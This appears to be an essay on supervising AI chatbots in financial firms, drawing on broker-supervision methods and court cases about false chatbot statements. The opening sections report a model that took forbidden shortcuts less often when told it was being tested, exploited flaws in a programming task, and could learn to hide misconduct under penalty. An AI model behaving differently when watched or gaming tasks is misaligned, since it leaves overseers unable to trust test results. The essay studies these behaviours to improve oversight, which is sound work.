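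A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

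If a model recognizes a share a of the tests, the rate that testers measure is

a × rate when it recognizes a test + (1 − a) × rate when it does not.

Given Fable 5.2's two rates, a tester would report 7 percent instead of 34 if the model recognized every test, and about 20 percent if it recognized half of them. These numbers come from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, which peralice calls very tentative, so they shouldn't be used to correct other results. But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts in most of a larger set of such traps, yet exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. A firm that relied on the traps would have thought the model more trustworthy than it was.

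Testers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by building it from real conversations, with customers' private details removed, instead of obvious traps. They can also run each test with and without a sentence announcing it, as peralice did. A large gap between the results is a strong warning, but a small gap is only mildly reassuring, since the model may have recognized the test both times. The same precautions apply to an AI judge, which might review a planted violation more strictly than a real one.

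The firm should also compare its test results with a random sample of real output from the same version of the chatbot. If the chatbot misstates a fee in one out of 1,000 test answers but one out of 100 real answers, the firm should act on the rate in real answers, even if it can't tell whether the model detected the tests or the tests were too easy. The model may sometimes treat a real conversation as a test, but the sample still shows what customers receive.

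## Where an AI system differs from a supervised employee

Financial firms developed their review methods for people. A language model writes the same kinds of messages as a broker, but nobody can fine it, and thousands of copies may be writing at once. Some of these differences make the methods less effective, while others allow checks that a compliance department could not run on its staff.

### Deterrence and what replaces it

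A firm that reads 1 percent of its brokers' emails may also improve the other 99 percent, because brokers don't know which ones it will read. In the simplest economic account, a "rational cheater" breaks a rule if

gain from the violation > chance of being caught × cost of being caught.

Suppose a broker can earn $2,000 from a misleading claim and would lose $500,000 in future income if dismissed. A 0.4 percent chance of being caught would cancel the gain, so reviewing even a small sample of messages could deter this broker.

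Real employees only partly fit the account. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied the rate of monitoring at a telemarketing company whose staff sought donations by phone and could report pledges nobody had made. Many employees behaved roughly like rational cheaters, but a substantial share did not respond to the changes. Whether employees responded was related to how they thought the company treated them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, which gives the number of employees as 768, adds that monitoring may harm the morale of honest staff.

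*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 US restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. The vendor's travel schedule largely determined when each restaurant got the software, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting. Identifiable theft fell by 22 percent, or $24 a week per restaurant, and the weekly reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Nearly all of the drop came from existing workers changing their behavior, and managers seem to have dismissed few people. Revenue rose by about 7 percent, perhaps because waiters worked harder for tips or because the software also stopped theft it could not identify.

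A chatbot has no tips or license to lose, so reading 1 percent of its answers doesn't improve the other 99 percent until someone uses the results to change the system. Some models take fewer shortcuts when their instructions mention a test, as Fable 5.2 did, but that is a poor substitute for deterrence because nobody knows how long the effect would last if every conversation carried the same warning.

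Firms and developers have to rely on correction instead of deterrence. A firm can edit the chatbot's instructions or add a filter, and a developer can retrain the model to make answers like those reviewers rejected less likely. When the cause of a bad answer is simple, correction is more dependable than deterrence, since many of the telemarketers ignored the monitoring.

Retraining a model is less predictable than correcting an employee, because the model may learn to avoid the rejected wording and keep making the same claim in other words. The model can also learn reviewers' mistakes. If Great Point had trained a model on its staff's decisions, the training data would have included 130 misleading emails labeled as compliant. A penalty can remove the evidence of misconduct without stopping it, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning suggests.

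Occasional spot checks are less effective for a chatbot than for brokers because the risk of being caught doesn't deter a chatbot. A brokerage can tolerate reviews that catch only a modest share of violations if that risk keeps most brokers honest. A firm with a chatbot needs either to catch a larger share or to test the chatbot better before release.

Deterrence still works on the companies that build and use the model. ThinkAdvisor's *'Naming and Shaming' Discourages Advisor Misconduct* (2025) reports that researchers ranked brokerage firms by misconduct in 2016 and published the names of the worst 20 but not the next 20. Only the named group had lower misconduct rates in 2024. The worst firms also had the most room to improve, so publicity may not explain the whole difference.

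Pressure on individuals can move them elsewhere. *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) examined FINRA's rules for closer scrutiny of brokers with misconduct records. According to Financial Planning's *FINRA rules pushed sketchy brokers toward insurance registration*, the study found that the rules may have nudged such brokers into insurance work, where supervision is laxer. A firm that drops a faulty model likewise leaves it available to everyone else, so it should tell the developer what went wrong.

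### One fault in every copy

Suppose a brokerage changes a fee, and 1,000 employees each serve 100 customers a day. If each employee independently has a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding the change, about ten of them will, and about 1,000 customers a day will hear the wrong fee. Now suppose one model serves all 100,000 customers and has the same 1 percent chance of getting the change wrong. The average number of misinformed customers is the same, but the model has a 1 percent chance of misinforming all 100,000 and otherwise misinforms none.

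Employees' errors are also correlated to some degree. *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (American Economic Association, 2024) reports that about 7 percent of advisers have serious misconduct records, but that the share reaches nearly 30 percent in some regions and firms. Walsh's *In financial services, branch managers are a powerful predictor of fraud* describes research that traces part of this pattern to middle managers. A manager who explains a product wrongly can mislead a whole branch, much as a bad prompt template misleads every customer it serves. The two differ in scale, since a branch may have 20 brokers and a template may produce a million answers.

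Copies of a model can also answer similar questions differently. A May 2026 judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, describes how a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, answered three similar questions about the company's two managing directors. It called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments. Both men are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training, and the last two specialist titles do not exist. A lookback that searched only for the first title would have missed the other two answers.

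When a consumer association complained, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off. It then instructed the model to respond neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that suppressed the word in answers. Because there was only one system to fix, these changes covered every later conversation, which a memo to 1,000 brokers could not guarantee. However, the filter presumably blocked some true statements as well, because the website had also advertised doctors, some of them former employees, who did hold specialist titles.

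Shared faults make random sampling more effective, because a fault in every answer on a common subject turns up almost at once. But later review protects customers less, because many may already have the wrong answer by then. After finding one violation, the firm should search other customers' conversations for the same fault, whereas with a broker it would read more of that broker's email.

### Running the same question again

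A firm cannot put a broker back in an earlier phone call to see whether they would make the same promise. The nearest equivalent to testing an AI system before release is the licensing exam, which measures what a broker knows but reveals little about what the broker will say to a customer who is about to leave.

A firm can ask a chatbot the same question as often as it likes. This matters because most models choose their words partly at random, so one good answer proves little. Suppose Aesthetify's chatbot had invented a specialist title in 10 percent of its replies to a certain question. A tester who asked once would probably have seen nothing wrong, but one who asked 30 times would have had a

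1 − 0.9^30 = 96 percent

chance of seeing the fault.

The Hamm court thought the company should have dealt with this before launch, because people considering cosmetic treatment obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company later fixed the fault with little effort. The court left open whether a company would also be responsible for false answers that a user provoked with leading questions. A careful firm should test leading questions too, since customers often ask them without meaning to provoke a false answer.

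Rerunning a conversation also helps a firm find the cause of a bad answer. Suppose a chatbot told a customer that a fund could not lose value, and the firm suspects a line in the chatbot's instructions that tells it to be reassuring. The firm can run the conversation 200 times with the line and 200 times without it. If the false promise appears 40 times with the line and twice without, the line causes most of the false promises, but not all. When a broker makes such a promise, the firm can only ask why and decide whether to believe the answer.

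An exact rerun needs the same model version, instructions, conversation and documents, and the same responses from any outside tools. A firm can't do one if it stored only the final answer or if its provider has retired the model. *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210* (Gupta, 2026), the letter that urged brokers to supervise the model instead of the message, warns that generative models drift as developers update them and as prompts change, so an exact rerun becomes harder the longer a firm waits.

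This difference strengthens the financial methods the most. Planted messages, lookbacks and tests after a change take less work and are more informative when the firm can repeat them at will, though it still has to review real conversations.

### Whether review can keep up with the text

A model can write answers far faster than people can read them. If a chatbot produces a million answers a month and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, reading them all takes more than 8,300 hours and, at $60 an hour, costs $500,000 a month. Having a person approve every message is therefore impractical for a chatbot that writes a new answer to each question.

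Software can read text as fast as AI writes it, and the price of automated review tends to fall along with the price of generating text. FINRA accepts that AI tools can be part of a reasonable supervisory system if firms vet, test and monitor them, and it is exploring using AI in its own reviews of communications. Optimists conclude that automated review will always keep pace with automated writing.

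That is true only of the first step. In the following example, software costs a fifth of a cent per answer at first and flags 1 percent of answers, and a person takes two minutes to read each flag:

| | Now | Ten times the text, software at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a month | 1 million | 10 million |
| Cost of the automated check | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Flags for people to read | 10,000 | 100,000 |
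| Cost of reading the flags | $20,000 | $200,000 |

The automated check costs the same as before, but the queue for human review is ten times as long. To keep the queue at 10,000 answers, the firm would have to cut the share it flags to 0.1 percent without losing recall. Cheaper software may also help, because the firm can afford a better model to recheck each flag, but adding models helps only if they make different errors.

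A firm can also reduce the amount of new text it has to review. In its July proposal, FINRA asks what difficulties firms have in supervising automatic factual messages, such as account balances, order updates and price alerts. A language model doesn't need to write these. If ordinary software inserts the number into a fixed sentence, a principal can approve the sentence once and engineers can check the source of the number.

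Speed thus makes automated detection more valuable and routine human reading less practical.

### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

When a broker lies to a customer, a regulator can punish both the broker and the firm. A chatbot holds no license, so when it gives a customer false information, the regulator can punish only the firm and the people who run or supervise the system. Some companies have tried to treat the chatbot as a separate party whose statements are not their own.

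In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay the customer 812 Canadian dollars, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. Aesthetify made a fuller version of the argument before a court in Hamm. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had trained it only on accurate material from the website, and that customers know AI makes mistakes. The court held that the chatbot was a technical means of communication and that the company had sufficient control over it, as it showed by fixing it quickly. Under that reasoning, few companies could deny having control, since almost any company can filter its chatbot or switch it off. The court also held the company responsible for its contractor's work and found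 that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answers.

Aesthetify had to stop making the claims and pay €260 toward the cost of the consumer association's warning letter. Each culpable breach of the order could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for the managing directors. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the judgment was not final in June and could be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

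In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, a regional court in Munich reached a similar result against Google. It granted a publisher and its subsidiary most of the injunction they sought over AI search summaries that linked them to scams and subscription traps. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The court instead called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities," Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* They welcome the ruling as the kind of accountability that AI needs. Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International.

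In January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result when it dismissed a user's claim over an AI app's false answers. The user had asked about a university, and the app's answers described a campus that did not exist, maintained that it was real and included a promise of 100,000 yuan if this was wrong. Sixth Tone reports that the user sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court held that the promise did not express the developer's intent and that the developer had not authorized the system to make it. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault, so an error alone does not create liability.

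The cases can be reconciled because their facts and remedies differed. Aesthetify's chatbot was advertising Aesthetify's own doctors, while the Chinese app was answering a general question about someone else's campus. The German courts ordered companies to stop making false statements, whereas the Chinese user sought damages. A broker's chatbot that describes the broker's own products is much closer to Aesthetify's.

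DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Hamm and Air Canada decisions may point toward companies being, in effect, strictly liable for what their website chatbots say. That seems too strong on this evidence. A court can order a company to stop without finding it at fault, and even in Hamm the later fines require a culpable breach. Good review might therefore not have excused Aesthetify's original false claims, but it could matter a great deal if the chatbot makes such a claim again. In China, records of filters, warnings and incidents may affect the outcome of the original case too.

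DLA Piper had found no similar US decision by June 2026. Quinn Emanuel describes a pending suit that seeks more than $100 million from Google over an allegedly fabricated statement that led customers to cancel contracts. A federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January. A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

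These rulings change little for US brokerages, since FINRA already holds them responsible for AI-generated communications. Suspending or barring the author does not work as a sanction when the author is an AI system, but naming a responsible principal becomes more important, because no broker shares the blame. FINRA's proposal also suggests that firms consider the qualifications and experience of whoever supervises or validates an AI tool.

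### Reading customers' conversations

A chatbot's customers are less likely than brokers to expect anyone to read what they write. A brokerage's archive also contains letters from customers, some of them very personal. But reviewing a chatbot's output depends much more on the customer's words than reviewing a broker's messages does, and most conversations with a general-purpose chatbot have nothing to do with the company's business.

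Random review is the most intrusive method for each violation found. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages with 20 violations, a person reading at random opens 499 harmless messages for every violation. A person reading the detector's flags opens 20 for every violation, and one reading only what a good language model passes on opens three or four. Firms still need random review to learn what their detectors miss.

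A firm can reduce the harm to customers' privacy and still sample conversations at random. Software can mask names and account numbers, although masking is imperfect, because a customer who writes "I'm the only dentist on the island" can be identified without a name. A reviewer can start with the AI's answer and the question before it, and open the rest of the conversation only after recording a reason. The firm should also tell customers that people may read their conversations, even though some customers will then say less.

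Storing conversations can also be a legal problem, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. A legal duty to keep records can justify storage, and Plyler (2025) notes in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* that FINRA's retention requirements extend to chatbot output. A developer outside finance often has no such duty, so the possibility of wanting to search conversations later is a weak reason to keep them all. Stored conversations can also reach people well outside the review team, as happened when a court ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's exchanges.

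One compromise is to keep the model's answer, version and instructions for years and delete the customer's messages sooner, where the law allows it. The firm could still search the answers for a misquoted fee, but it could not rerun the conversation and might not be able to tell what "No, that can't happen" referred to. The answers may also repeat private details, so they need masking too.

Privacy therefore weakens human sampling, and it rules out a full lookback if the developer has deleted the conversations. Invented test questions can fill part of the gap because they don't reveal any user's conversations.
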